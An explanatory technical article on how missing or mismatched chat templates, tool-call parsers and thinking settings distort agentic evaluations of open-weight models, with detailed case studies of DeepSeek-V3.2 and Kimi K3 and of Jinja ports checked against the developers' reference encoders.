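# Missing and mismatched chat templates in agentic evaluations of open-weight models

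## What a chat template does and why agents depend on it

A chat template converts a conversation into the single string of text that a language model takes as input. It is usually a short program in Jinja, a language for filling in blanks in text, and developers normally publish it with the model. Applying the template to a list of messages is called rendering.

Templates matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When a company sells access to a model over the internet, its own servers apply the template, and customers rarely have to think about it. Whoever runs an open-weight model, including researchers testing what it can do, must apply the template themselves. If they format a conversation differently from how the developers did in training, the model still answers, often sensibly, but its answers tend to be worse. Hugging Face's post *Chat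 Templates* (2023) calls wrong formatting a "silent error" because no error message appears.

A missing or mismatched template can be especially damaging in agentic evaluations, where a model works through a task by calling tools such as a command line or a search engine. In these evaluations, the template formats the tool definitions, calls and results as well as the conversation, and one mistake in it can recur at every step.

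### How a text predictor comes to hold a conversation

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers first train it on a vast body of text to produce a base model, which will continue any document. They then train it further on conversations, but the model still processes its input in the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for its Transformers software library, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

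Developers use special tokens, which are vocabulary items reserved for marking structure, to show where one speaker stops and the next begins. *Key Concepts*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen models, lists three in addition to 151,643 ordinary tokens. They mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn.

In training, the model repeatedly sees a header made up of a start mark and the word "assistant", then a reply, then an end mark. It learns to write a reply after this header and to finish with the end mark. When someone later uses the model, the template puts the same marks around the new messages and adds an assistant header with nothing after it, called the generation prompt. The model continues from there, and the software stops it at the end mark. Hugging Face warns that without this header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

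The choice of marks is arbitrary, and developers use different ones. The same documentation compares two chat models built on one base model, Mistral-7B. One wraps each user message in instruction tags, while the other puts a role token before each speaker's message. DeepSeek's notes for its V3.1 model list dedicated tokens for the user and the assistant, and several more for the parts of each tool call. A thinking token follows the assistant token, and its opening or closing form determines whether the model reasons before it answers, so getting that token wrong switches the model into a different mode.

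Some developers deliberately train models on varied tool formats. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model trained on all nine combinations of three ways of presenting tools and three ways of calling them, so that it would not overfit to one syntax. Such a model may well tolerate a wrong guess about the format better than most, but an evaluator cannot assume this of a model whose training is unknown.

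### ChatML, and how templates came to travel with models

The most influential of these formats is ChatML (Chat Markup Language), which OpenAI introduced in March 2023 when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that developers would send a list of messages, with ChatML as the underlying format. The GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) preserved a copy of the specification in *openai's chat markup language*. Each message has a header, which names the speaker, and contents. The specification shows a conversation both as a list that keeps special tokens separate from ordinary text and as one raw string. It labels the raw string unsafe because a user who types the special tokens into a message can forge a turn. Microsoft still let its cloud customers write the raw string themselves, and its *Chat Markup Language ChatML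 (Preview)* advised them to set the token that ends a message as the signal to stop generating.

OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would no longer document changes to ChatML, according to *Chat Templates*, a newsletter article from Asimov's Addendum. In the five months before that, ChatML had largely become the default for open-weight models. But the published version handled only text and had incomplete support for tools and reasoning, so other developers filled the gaps in their own ways. As a result, two models that both "use ChatML" can need quite different text for a tool call. OpenAI's own formats also changed. An example that OpenAI (2024) published has a separate field for a message's recipient, such as a Python tool, and the company later documented a new format, Harmony, for its gpt-oss models.

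In 2023, people who ran open-weight models had to look for the right format in the model's description, which did not always include it, and write the code by hand. The Transformers library kept one format per model class, so every LLaMA-class model got the same format however it had been trained. In October 2023, Hugging Face began letting developers save a Jinja template with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens and that users download along with the weights. The company had considered a simpler scheme of fixed prefixes and suffixes for each role but found it too inflexible for several existing models.

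Storing the template with the tokenizer solved the problem only for releases that include a correct template. Some do not; DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came with Python code instead. Some serving programs use a default format when they find no template.

### One exchange rendered twice

In a short example exchange, a system message asks for brief answers, and the model has one tool, which counts the lines in a file. The user asks how long a file called notes.txt is, the model calls the tool, and the tool returns 42. The middle column of the table describes how this exchange looks in ChatML with the tool conventions that Qwen documents for its Qwen3 models. The right-hand column describes what someone without a template might write by guessing.

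| Part of the exchange | ChatML with Qwen3's tool conventions | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Start mark, the word "system", a line break, the instruction | The instruction alone, as an opening paragraph |
| Tool definition | In the same system turn: a heading, a formal description of the tool in JSON between a pair of tags, and a rule for how to write a call; then the end mark | An informal sentence that gives the tool's name and purpose |
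| User's request | Start mark, the word "user", a line break, the question, end mark | The word "User", a colon, the question |
| Tool call | Start mark, the word "assistant", a line break, a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments between a pair of tool-call tags, end mark | The word "Assistant", a colon, the call written like a line of Python |
| Tool result | A new user turn, with 42 between a pair of tool-response tags | The word "Tool", a colon, 42 |
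| Opening for the answer | Start mark, the word "assistant", a line break | The word "Assistant", a colon |

The two versions are different sequences to the model, though a person would read them as the same conversation. The start mark is one token with one learned function, while "User" and a colon are ordinary text that also appears in interviews and forum posts. The naive version also has no end marks, so nothing in it separates a finished turn from an unfinished one, and the model may write the user's next line. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on how language models work, lists this behavior among the typical symptoms of a mismatch, along with echoing the user and ignoring the system message.

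The naive version's handling of the tool does more harm to an agent. It describes the tool in a form that Qwen3's documented format doesn't use, and it doesn't say how to write a call. A model that calls the tool anyway might use the form it learned in training, copy the naive version's Python-like form, or mix the two. Software that looks for the tool-call tags will find them only in the first case.

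The row for the tool result shows that even a well-informed guess can fail. Qwen treats tool results as special user messages, so Qwen3's rendered text has no "tool" role. Someone who knew that Qwen3 uses ChatML might reasonably open a turn with that role, and would get every marker right but the role wrong.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, says that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model after reinforcement learning, even when it is the only difference between the template and the text the model was trained on.

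### From harness to model and back

In an evaluation, a program called the harness runs the exchange live. It sends the messages, executes the tool calls and returns the results. Usage of the word varies, and this confusion prompted Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Anthropic calls this program the agent harness or scaffold, and uses "evaluation harness" for the larger system that hands out tasks and grades the outcomes. The serving stack sits between the harness and the model. It is the software that loads the weights, renders inputs, generates text and parses outputs.

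A model's input can have the wrong format because nobody applied the chat template. *Chat Templates*, from the documentation for the widely used evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness, says that users have to turn this option on. The serving stack may also apply the wrong template. vLLM, a popular serving program, lets users override the template released with a model and ships several of its own, some of them edited versions of the official ones. Even with the correct template, if the harness renders the conversation to text and then tokenizes it separately, the tokenizer may add a second copy of the opening token. Raschka notes that the decoded prompt will look almost identical to the correct one.

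A few mismatches produce an explicit error, which makes them easier for an evaluator to catch. vLLM's *Tool Calling* reports that Mistral's template for the Transformers format requires tool call IDs of exactly nine digits. vLLM generates longer IDs, so the template stops with an error.

The model outputs raw text, and a parser must find the tool calls in it, separate them from any reasoning and pass them to the harness in a standard form. vLLM users choose the parser separately from the template, from a list of more than twenty. Models from the same developer can need different parsers, as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-Coder do. If the model writes a valid call in a different syntax from the one the parser is built for, the harness receives the call as ordinary text.

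Even the right parser can have bugs. Laguna's developers found that vLLM's parsers were written on the assumption that each streamed piece of output contained exactly one token. When a piece contained several, the parser could silently drop whatever followed a boundary, such as the one between reasoning and a tool call. Another parser checked whether the model had finished reasoning by searching the whole prompt for a closing thinking mark, so a mark left over from an earlier turn could make it treat the reasoning as finished too early. Tests with a single question and answer can't reveal this bug because they have no earlier turns.

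vLLM can also force the model's output to fit the tool's formal description. In its "required" mode every call is certain to parse, though vLLM is careful to promise no more than that about its quality. The cost is that the model must then call a tool at every turn, whether or not the task needs one, which makes it a somewhat different test.

After a tool call, the harness adds the parsed call and the tool's result to the list of messages, and the template renders the whole history again for the next step. This can introduce small changes. In the example in Qwen's *Function Calling*, vLLM returns a call's arguments as a string, whereas Qwen3's format has them as a JSON object. If a template encoded that string again, the next prompt would contain the call in a different form from the one the model wrote.

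### What agentic tasks add

For a plain question, the template only marks one user turn and opens one reply, but errors there can still lower scores. Asimov's Addendum cites a comparison in which Llama-2 scored 53.1% with its template and 46.3% without it. An agentic task also sends tool definitions, tool results and dozens of earlier turns through the template, and with some models the model's own earlier reasoning too. Qwen's rule is that reasoning belongs only in the final round, except while the model is in the middle of a chain of tool calls. A harness that strips out all earlier reasoning breaks that rule during these chains, where an agent spends most of its time.

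*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian et al., 2026) measured how much these choices matter on BFCL, a standard benchmark of tool calling. Three Qwen models received the same multi-turn histories either in their own template, with a separate turn for each message, or packed into a single user turn, as in some earlier research. The models scored about 6–8% better with their own template. Keeping earlier reasoning in the history added roughly another 2–5% for the models that reason. These results come from small models on one benchmark. The packed version was still inside a valid user turn, so a cruder guess at the template could plausibly lower scores more.

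Suppose the model correctly asks for a list of files, but the parser misses the request. The harness may take the message for a final answer and end the run. Or it may reply that no tool was called, or ask the model to continue, in which case the model's next input wrongly indicates that it made no call. The model may then sensibly stop using a tool that appears not to work, and a grader reading only the outcome would see an agent that gave up on its tools.

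### The arithmetic of lost calls

Even a small rate of lost tool calls can sharply lower scores on long tasks. Suppose the parser loses 2% of tool calls at random and a single loss ends the run. The chance of completing 50 calls without a loss is then 0.98^50, or about 36%. A model that would otherwise solve 70% of such tasks would solve only 0.70 × 0.36, or about 25%.

Parser failures lower scores much more on longer tasks. If the same model could solve 70% of tasks at every length with a working parser, these failures would reduce its score to 57% on tasks of 10 calls and about 1% on tasks of 200. On a graph, the model would appear unable to sustain long work, even though the parser caused the entire decline.

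This format failure is a confound, meaning a cause of the score other than the ability under test. More runs do not remove it and only give a more precise estimate of 25%, when the ability the evaluator wants to measure is 70%. Templates are one of several confounds in tool-calling tests. Liu and colleagues also found that a few extra instructions in the system prompt could raise the multi-turn score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, by at least as much as the gains usually credited to reinforcement learning.

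Retries can repair most of the damage if the losses are random. If the harness reports the missing call and the model sends it again, the call is lost permanently only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.04% of the time. About 98% of 50-call runs then lose no calls permanently, and the score recovers to 69%, with a few turns wasted on retries. Agents do recover from rejected calls in practice. *K2-Horizon* mentions traces in which the model supplied an argument under the wrong name, got a validation error and tried again. In that case, though, the harness had detected the call and could report what was wrong with it.

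Parsers rarely lose calls at random. A parser that fails on two calls in one message, or on an argument that contains a list, will fail the same way on the second attempt. The same loss rate can produce any score from zero to nearly the true one, depending on where the losses fall. If the parser always misses the call that submits the finished work, it loses one call in 50, or 2%, and every run fails. If all the losses fall in 2% of the runs, the other 98% are unaffected and the model scores 69%.

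An early loss may also make later mistakes more likely. On long series of very simple steps, researchers have found that models make more errors when their history already contains their own errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), limiting the history to the most recent turns improved performance significantly, while asking the model to check itself did not fully fix the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes evidence that, in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the effect does not depend on model size but disappears when the model reasons before answering. Those errors were the models' own mistakes in lookups and sums, so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that a history full of lost calls has the same effect.

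So an evaluator who knows the loss rate still cannot correct the score from that rate alone. Dividing 25% by 0.36 recovers the true 70% only if calls are lost at random and each loss ends the run. To check this, someone has to read the raw output and see which calls are missing.

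## DeepSeek-V3.2: Python code in place of a template

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, on December 1, 2025. The model has a new format for tool calls and can reason between calls, which DeepSeek calls "thinking with tools". Templates for earlier DeepSeek models did not cover these changes, and the release did not include a new Jinja template. Instead, DeepSeek's repository has a folder of Python code containing a script that renders messages, a test script, and three sample inputs with their expected outputs.

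DeepSeek announces in its model card, which the Hugging Face user Terom reposted in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, that there is no Jinja template, and it refers readers to the Python code. This code is a reference encoder, the developer's own code for rendering messages. Anyone who writes a template can check it against this encoder.

The same script includes a parser, but DeepSeek warns that it handles only well-formed output and needs more error handling before production use. In vLLM's copy of the code, a single missing line break in a tool call can raise an error. An evaluator who used this parser unmodified and counted every error as a failed run would have scored the model partly on its formatting.

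### From messages to tokens

The card's example has three messages. The user says hello, the assistant replies with a greeting and the stored reasoning "thinking...", and the user asks what 1+1 is. The encoder renders them as one string, which the tokenizer turns into 21 tokens.

| Rendered text, in order | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| Mark for the beginning of the text | 0 |
| User mark, "hello" | 128803, 33310 |
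| Assistant mark, closing thinking mark | 128804, 128799 |
| "Hello! I am DeepSeek.", end mark | Eight ordinary tokens, then 1 |
| User mark, "1+1=?" | 128803, 19, 13, 19, 127252 |
| Assistant mark, opening thinking mark | 128804, 128798 |

The stored reasoning is gone, and only a closing thinking tag appears before the greeting, as if the model had replied without reasoning. The final token opens a new block of reasoning.

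To call tools, the model writes a block of tags containing each function's name and arguments. Each argument has a label showing whether it is a string. The model writes strings as they are, without quotation marks, and writes lists and objects in JSON. Tool results have their own tags and come directly after the model's end marker, with no user marker in between.

DeepSeek's encoder also reads the list of tools from inside a message, whereas standard software passes it to the template separately from the messages. If developers porting the encoder missed this difference, the rendered conversation would contain no tool definitions.

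### The thinking switch

The encoder's main option, thinking_mode, has two values, "thinking" and "chat". Switching it to "chat" in the example changes only the last of the 21 tokens, from the opening thinking mark to the closing one, which turns reasoning off, as in V3.1. In an agent run, chat mode also puts a closing mark after every batch of tool results and leaves all earlier reasoning out of the history.

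DeepSeek's parser must also be given the mode. If an evaluator renders in one mode and parses in the other, the parser raises an error because the closing mark is either absent or in the wrong place. But if the evaluator mistakenly uses chat mode for both, the parser raises no error.

The other option, drop_thinking, should control whether reasoning from before the latest user message stays in the prompt. In vLLM's copy, the prompt omits that reasoning whether the option is on or off. Turning it on removes the older reasoning in a separate step, but the function that writes out each message leaves it out anyway. A port that kept the older reasoning when drop_thinking is off would include text in the prompt that DeepSeek's format omits.

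V3.2 keeps or discards its earlier reasoning depending on where the latest user message falls. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), explains why. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model discarded its reasoning when the next round of messages arrived. With tools, that approach forced the model to work through the whole problem again for each call. V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning while only tool results come in, and discards it when the user sends a new message. The tool calls and results stay in the history either way.

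The encoder leaves out the reasoning behind earlier calls when a new user message arrives, so the model loses that reasoning if the harness returns tool results as user messages. An agent about to make its thirtieth call would see none of the reasoning behind the first 29, but it could read all of it if the harness had returned the results as tool messages. The agent programs Roo Code and Terminus return results as user messages, and DeepSeek recommends running them with thinking off.

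A mismatched field name could have the same effect. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 Usage Guide*, DeepSeek's service puts the reasoning in a field named `reasoning_content`, while vLLM recommends `reasoning`. vLLM's encoder reads only `reasoning`. Unless another part of the software renames the field, a harness that sends back `reasoning_content` loses the reasoning. The prompt then contains an empty pair of thinking tags before each past tool call, and no error appears.

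### Degrees of "missing"

The Transformers library looks for a Jinja template among the tokenizer's files and cannot load a Python script from another folder instead. In burrowswang's discussion *Humble request for a stable vLLM/SGLang deployment setup for DeepSeek-V3.2*, one user started a server successfully and then got an error because the tokenizer had no chat template. An error like this wastes time but does not distort a score. Sending the model raw text, however, produces no error. For example, Hugging Face's automatic instructions for Terom's copy of the model have it continue "Once upon a time," as if it were a base model.

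DeepSeek-V3.2 comes with a complete description of its format, but the description is Python code that standard software doesn't load. This is much milder than the worst case, in which a developer publishes weights with no description and evaluators have to infer the format from the special tokens and the model's output. Other models have Jinja templates, but in an unusual place. For example, vLLM's guide *DeepSeek-V3.1* tells users to name a separate template file in the launch command if they want tool calls.

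An evaluator of V3.2 therefore had to translate a known format rather than guess at one, and could check the result against test cases. Some users preferred this arrangement. In *miss chat template file?*, a discussion that reking started, one participant found ordinary Python easier to read and debug than Jinja.

### What users did in the first weeks

Others in that discussion wanted a template that worked immediately. One tried the template from V3.2-Exp, an experimental predecessor, and reported that it looked normal when no tool calls were involved. An evaluator who tested it with a few chat questions would also have seen nothing wrong, and would then have run an agentic benchmark with the wrong tool format.

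On December 2, the day after the release, QuantTrio uploaded a quantized copy of the model, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2-AWQ*, QuantTrio is using the V3.1 template, with thinking off by default, while it waits for an official one. The suggested launch command also uses the V3.1 tool-call parser. The copy had at least 43,415 downloads in one month.

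Anyone who evaluated this copy as instructed would have requested and parsed tool calls in the old format. If the model used that format, the run would have appeared normal, but the score would have been for a compressed V3.2 that did not reason and used an earlier model's tool format. If the model wrote calls in its new format instead, the parser would have missed them, and in either case the result would have been listed in a table as DeepSeek-V3.2.

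A user in burrowswang's discussion had an AI model translate the encoder into Jinja and reported that the port worked for tool calls and structured output but stayed in chat mode whatever the settings. But the template's code turns thinking on by default, so an evaluator who read it would have expected the model to think. An evaluation log might well have recorded thinking as on while the model answered without it.

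vLLM built DeepSeek's encoder into its own code, which avoided most of these problems. Users select it with a tokenizer setting when they start the server. However, vLLM leaves thinking off unless each request turns it on. An evaluator who chose the right tokenizer setting and stopped there would have had a correct format, working tool calls and the scores of a model that wasn't reasoning.

vLLM also puts the tool definitions in a new system message, ahead of any the evaluator has written. When the tools and the instructions share one system message, DeepSeek's encoder writes the instructions first. This may not matter to the model, but a byte-by-byte comparison, like the one described later for Kimi K3, would reveal it.

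### What the mistakes might have cost

Evaluators could easily run into this problem with V3.2, but no one in these accounts measured how much a wrong template changed its agentic scores.

vLLM did publish two accuracy checks, both on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the model scored 95.6% when vLLM sent it raw text with no chat template at all. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, with the encoder in use and thinking on, it scored 93.3%, close to DeepSeek's own 93.1%. The AIME result suggests that vLLM's version of the encoder works for single questions. The GSM8K result is a warning against using easy questions to test a template, since the model did very well without one.

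DeepSeek's comparison of its two modes gives a rough size for one possible mistake, leaving thinking off by accident. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports these scores on seven agentic benchmarks, the first four for general tool use and the rest for coding and command-line work:

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 | 11.5 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 | 9.6 |
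| MCP-Universe | 38.6 | 45.9 | 7.3 |
| τ²-bench | 77.2 | 80.3 | 3.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 9.3 |
| SWE Multilingual | 68.9 | 70.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 | 1.0 |

This mistake alone would have lowered the model's MCP-Mark score by almost a third. On SWE Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the drop would have been too small to notice. DeepSeek used a correct format in both modes, so the table doesn't show how much an old tool format or lost calls would lower scores.

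It is also unknown how much losing reasoning between steps lowers the model's score. DeepSeek reported a Terminal Bench result with Terminus only in non-thinking mode, where the model scored 39.3, and used the Claude Code harness for its headline score of 46.4. A thinking-mode run with Terminus would have helped measure the effect.

### DeepSeek V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek also released its next models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, without a Jinja template. The V4 model card repeats the notice about the missing template and points to a new Python encoder. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* reproduces the notice for a later version of Flash. So when the US government tested V4 Pro, the model had no standard template.

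V4's results also show that an agentic score is a poor way to detect that thinking is off. V4-Pro scored 94.0% on a February 2026 mathematics competition with thinking set to "high" and 31.7% with thinking off. On SWE Verified, it scored 79.4% and 73.6%, respectively. The 31.7% in mathematics would make an evaluator suspicious, but they could easily take 73.6% on SWE Verified for the model's real ability.

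Outside developers had more to work with by this time. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4 Encoding* includes a written description of the format along with the code. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of models, wrote a Jinja template for V4. Its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF* reports testing the template for equivalence with the official format on more than 4,000 conversations.

V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026, again without a Jinja template. According to the copy of its card in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, DeepSeek supplied a Python encoder with tests. It also added a library for production use that renders prompts and parses complete and streamed output. An October update to the weights kept the prompt format and still had no Jinja template.

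The card also gives scores for V4.1-Flash in eight harness setups, ranging from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Scores vary so much between harnesses that an evaluator whose result is a few points below a published score can't assume that the template is the cause.

The default for thinking also changed. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that a request with no settings now runs with thinking on, at an effort of 50 out of 100. An evaluator who ran the same script on both models without setting the option would have compared V3.2 with thinking off to V4.1-Flash with thinking on, and credited the whole difference to the newer model. The effort level "high" means 75 on DeepSeek's own service but 50 in the open encoder and vLLM, and DeepSeek's published scores use 100.

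## Kimi K3: a missing template rebuilt and checked byte by byte

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released the weights soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). UK and US government evaluators have tested the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, had a Jinja template, but K3, like DeepSeek-V3.2, came without one. Moonshot put the prompt format in a Python file, `encoding_k3.py`, which runs only if the user allows the Transformers library to execute code from the model's repository.

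Within hours, Unsloth uploaded a Jinja port. Unsloth needed one because its GGUF files, the format that the serving program llama.cpp loads, contain the template. Others who convert the model can copy the port, along with any mistakes in it.

One user compared this port with Moonshot's encoder and found that the two never produced the same text when a conversation included tools. The user then wrote a new template and proposed that Moonshot add it to the model's files on Hugging Face (pull request 66).

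### What a port has to reproduce

K3 writes a tool call as nested tags. The outer tag holds the tool's name and the call's position in the list, and each argument has its own inner tag with a key and a type. According to the notes for vLLM's K3 parser, a string appears as raw text and every other value appears as JSON. The string "42" and the number 42 therefore look identical between the tags, and only the type name distinguishes them. A port that used Python's "int" where K3's format has "number" would produce a type name that the model may never have been trained on.

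Names and keys also need escaping, because a quotation mark inside a tool's name would otherwise end the name early. K3's encoder replaces each ampersand with `&amp;` and then each quotation mark with `&quot;`. A port that reversed the order would turn a quotation mark into `&quot;` and then escape the new ampersand, producing `&amp;quot;`.

In tool definitions, the encoder sorts keys alphabetically at every level and omits optional spaces. The first line below shows part of a definition written with common JSON settings, and the second shows the same part in K3's style.

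`{"type": "string", "description": "City name"}`

`{"description":"City name","type":"string"}`

A program that reads JSON would treat the two lines as equal. A language model receives different tokens in a different order.

### What was wrong with the first port

The comparison, which the user reported to Unsloth on Hugging Face, covered 2,000 test conversations. None of the 1,176 that declared tools matched Moonshot's encoder exactly, while 419 of the 824 without tools did, or about half. As with DeepSeek-V3.2, testing only a few simple chats could easily have missed the differences.

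Unsloth had described the differences in key order and separators as cosmetic in a note at the top of its file. The comparison also found three differences that the note did not mention.

| Situation | Moonshot's encoder | Unsloth's early port |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation declares a tool | Sorted keys, no optional spaces | Different key order and separators |
| Two tool results arrive in the opposite order to the calls | Puts the results in the order of the calls | Labels the results in the order of the calls but leaves their contents in order of arrival |
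| A result names a different tool from the call it answers | Uses the name from the call | Uses the name from the result |
| The stored reasoning is a single space | Writes an empty reasoning block | Writes a block containing the space |

K3 may well tolerate the first of these differences. Key order has no meaning in JSON, and a model that has worked with many tools has processed definitions in many formats. But if Moonshot used this encoder in training, K3 was trained only on sorted, compact definitions. Laguna's developers reported that a single stray space could hurt their models' performance, so an evaluator cannot dismiss the difference just because it would seem trivial to a person.

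The misplaced results are much worse, because they give the model false information. In the user's example, the model requests the weather in Zurich and then the time. The time comes back first, and the port labels "14:00" as the weather. A capable model might notice that 14:00 is not a temperature. But if it had requested the contents of two similar files, it would be unlikely to notice the swap and might edit the wrong file.

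This fault appears only when a harness runs several calls at once and returns the results as they finish. Two evaluators using the same faulty port could therefore get quite different scores, depending on how their harnesses schedule the calls.

### The developer's encoder as the standard

The user tested the replacement template using Moonshot's encoder as the source of correct answers. The test script first checks that it has an exact, known version of the encoder, `encoding_k3.py`. It then compiles the template with the Transformers library's own function, gives the same messages to the encoder and the template, and compares the two resulting strings byte by byte. The encoder needs only Python's standard library, so the test runs without the model's weights or a GPU, on an ordinary computer that could not run the model itself.

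Some of the test conversations came from ChatLint, a set of automatic chat-template checks that the user appears to maintain. ChatLint has 49 conversation shapes and checks for faults such as unbalanced markers, messages in the wrong order, and earlier text that changes when a new message arrives. These checks need no reference encoder, so they can run on any template, but a template can pass them all and still use the wrong format.

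According to the pull request, only 14 of the 786 templates in ChatLint's collection pass without an error or a warning, and Moonshot published five of those 14. A warning doesn't necessarily mean that a template causes harm. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 deliberately removes old reasoning when the user sends a new message, and a check for changes in earlier text would presumably flag that.

The comparison with the encoder gave these results:

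| Test | Transformers | llama.cpp's engine |
|---|---|---|
| Renders of the 49 ChatLint shapes | 292 of 296 identical | 292 of 296 identical |
| Random conversations | 24,000 of 24,000 identical | 300 of 300 identical |
| Single values written as JSON | 29 of 29 identical | No separate result |

The random conversations deliberately included awkward cases, such as marker text typed by a user, quotation marks inside tool names, shuffled tool results, and messages with unknown roles. The single values included negative zero, very large integers, and emoji, which different programs often write in different ways.

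The test found no mismatch in 24,000 random conversations, so the true mismatch rate is very likely below about 1 in 8,000. When a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the approximate upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n at 95% confidence. For the 300 conversations tested in llama.cpp's engine, the limit is looser, at about 1 in 100. Both limits apply only to conversations like the ones the script generates, and a real harness may send different ones.

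The second engine needed its own test because llama.cpp uses minja, a smaller engine that lacks several of standard Jinja's functions. The standard commands for sorting and for producing compact JSON did not work in minja, so the user had to write routines for both inside the template.

### Arguments that arrive as a string

The four renders that differed had tool-call arguments that reached the template as a JSON string rather than a structured object, an exception the pull request documents. Moonshot's encoder parses the string and writes a separate tag for each argument. Jinja templates in Transformers have no access to a JSON parser, so the new template puts the whole string in a single block.

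Agent software commonly sends arguments as strings because OpenAI's API returns them that way and many other services copy its conventions. vLLM's K3 parser also returns a string, which it makes by assembling the separate argument tags into an object and converting that object. The harness sends the string back at the next step.

An exception that affected 1.4% of the test renders could therefore affect nearly every prompt in an agent run. After the first tool call, each new prompt would contain past calls in a form the model did not write, unless the serving stack parsed the strings before rendering. The 24,000 random conversations evidently contained no such arguments, because any would have caused a mismatch.

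The single block does preserve the content. Moonshot's encoder also uses this form when it cannot parse a call's arguments, and the pull request's author reasons that the model has therefore seen it before. If so, the model probably saw it mostly around malformed calls and may associate it with them. The model might also copy the form in its next call. vLLM's parser collects only argument tags, so it would pass on such a call with the tool's name and no arguments. This is unlikely when vLLM renders with Moonshot's encoder, as it normally does, but it could happen if someone overrides the encoder with a Jinja template.

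The remedy is to parse the strings before they reach the template, as the pull request recommends.

### A bug that one engine revealed

Another user, who was preparing compressed copies of K3, then tried the template in two recent versions of llama.cpp. Both stopped with an error whenever a tool result followed a tool call. The template stored tool results in a field named `items`, which was also the name of a built-in function in minja. When the template tried to add a result to the list, minja found the function instead and could not add to it.

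The author renamed the field to `tool_messages`, and all 28 of the tester's reference cases then passed. The problem had never appeared in Transformers. Neither person explained why the author's own runs in minja had passed. One possible reason is that the two used different versions of minja.

In an evaluation, this bug would have stopped every agent at its second step. The error message makes the cause easy to find, unless the harness only records a failed run and continues. The bug also means that a template's test results hold only for the engine version tested. The tester planned to keep direct tests alongside ChatLint, but gave a different reason, the exception for arguments that arrive as strings.

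These 28 cases are also the best independent support for the template, which matters because its author had an interest in promoting ChatLint. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* describes a separate port that uses a template by a user named Xenova, patched for minja. Its output was also identical to that of Moonshot's encoder in 28 of 28 cases.

### Faults in the encoder itself

While porting the encoder, the author noticed two problems in Moonshot's code. The first concerns the setting for how much the model reasons. The encoder adds a sentence to the prompt that lists "low", "medium", "high" and "max" as supported levels, but it stops with an error if anyone requests "medium". Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists only the other three. An exact port has to keep the incorrect sentence because the model presumably saw it in training.

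The second problem is more dangerous for an evaluator because it causes no error. The encoder handles messages from the system, the user, the assistant and tools, and skips messages with any other role. OpenAI now prefers the role "developer" for instructions that used to come from "system". If a harness follows that convention and nothing converts the role first, K3 never receives those instructions. They might contain the task's rules or the required answer format, and the model would then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

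A byte-by-byte comparison cannot find this fault, because a perfect port drops the same message as the original and the two outputs match. An evaluator can find it by putting a distinctive word in every message and searching the rendered prompt for each word.

The released encoder also differs from Moonshot's paid service in at least one respect. The service lets a developer write the beginning of the model's reply and have the model continue it, but the encoder treats that text as a finished message and starts a new reply, as bibibi12345 pointed out in *Partial Mode Support*. A harness that relies on this feature would give the model different input on the two systems, even if it ported the encoder exactly.

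### The same text can become different tokens

Two prompts with identical text can still have different tokens. K3's markers are special tokens, but the same characters can also appear as ordinary text in a user message or tool output, for example when an agent opens a file that documents K3's format.

A Hugging Face user found this problem in a standard tokenizer proposed for K3. The proposed tokenizer matched Moonshot's on all 1,016 strings in a test of ordinary encoding. The user then put the characters of K3's end-of-message marker between "hello" and "world" and set both tokenizers to treat them as plain text. Moonshot's produced eight ordinary tokens, but the proposed one ignored the setting and produced four, including the real end-of-message token. If a tool result contained those characters during an agent run, that token would make the result appear to end partway through.

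vLLM avoids this by calling Moonshot's encoder and tokenizing each part during rendering, while it still knows which parts are markers. Few benchmark tasks contain K3's markers as text, so the problem probably affects few scores. An evaluator who wants full certainty should still compare token numbers as well as text.

Reusing the K2 template for K3, as QuantTrio reused V3.1's for DeepSeek-V3.2, could fail in two ways. Another user on Hugging Face found that K3's tokenizer still registers seven markers with K2 names and assigns them IDs beyond the model's declared vocabulary. One of the tokenizer's two main functions returns those invalid IDs, which would probably crash the model. The other splits the markers into ordinary text, so the model would run, but with a format it was not trained on.

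### What an inexact port might cost

Nobody in these discussions ran K3 on a benchmark with both the exact and the inexact template. The comparison with Moonshot's encoder showed that Unsloth's early port gave the model the wrong text in every test conversation with tools, but not whether or how much this affected task scores. The result would still be 0 matches out of 1,176 if the only fault were a missing space that the model ignored.

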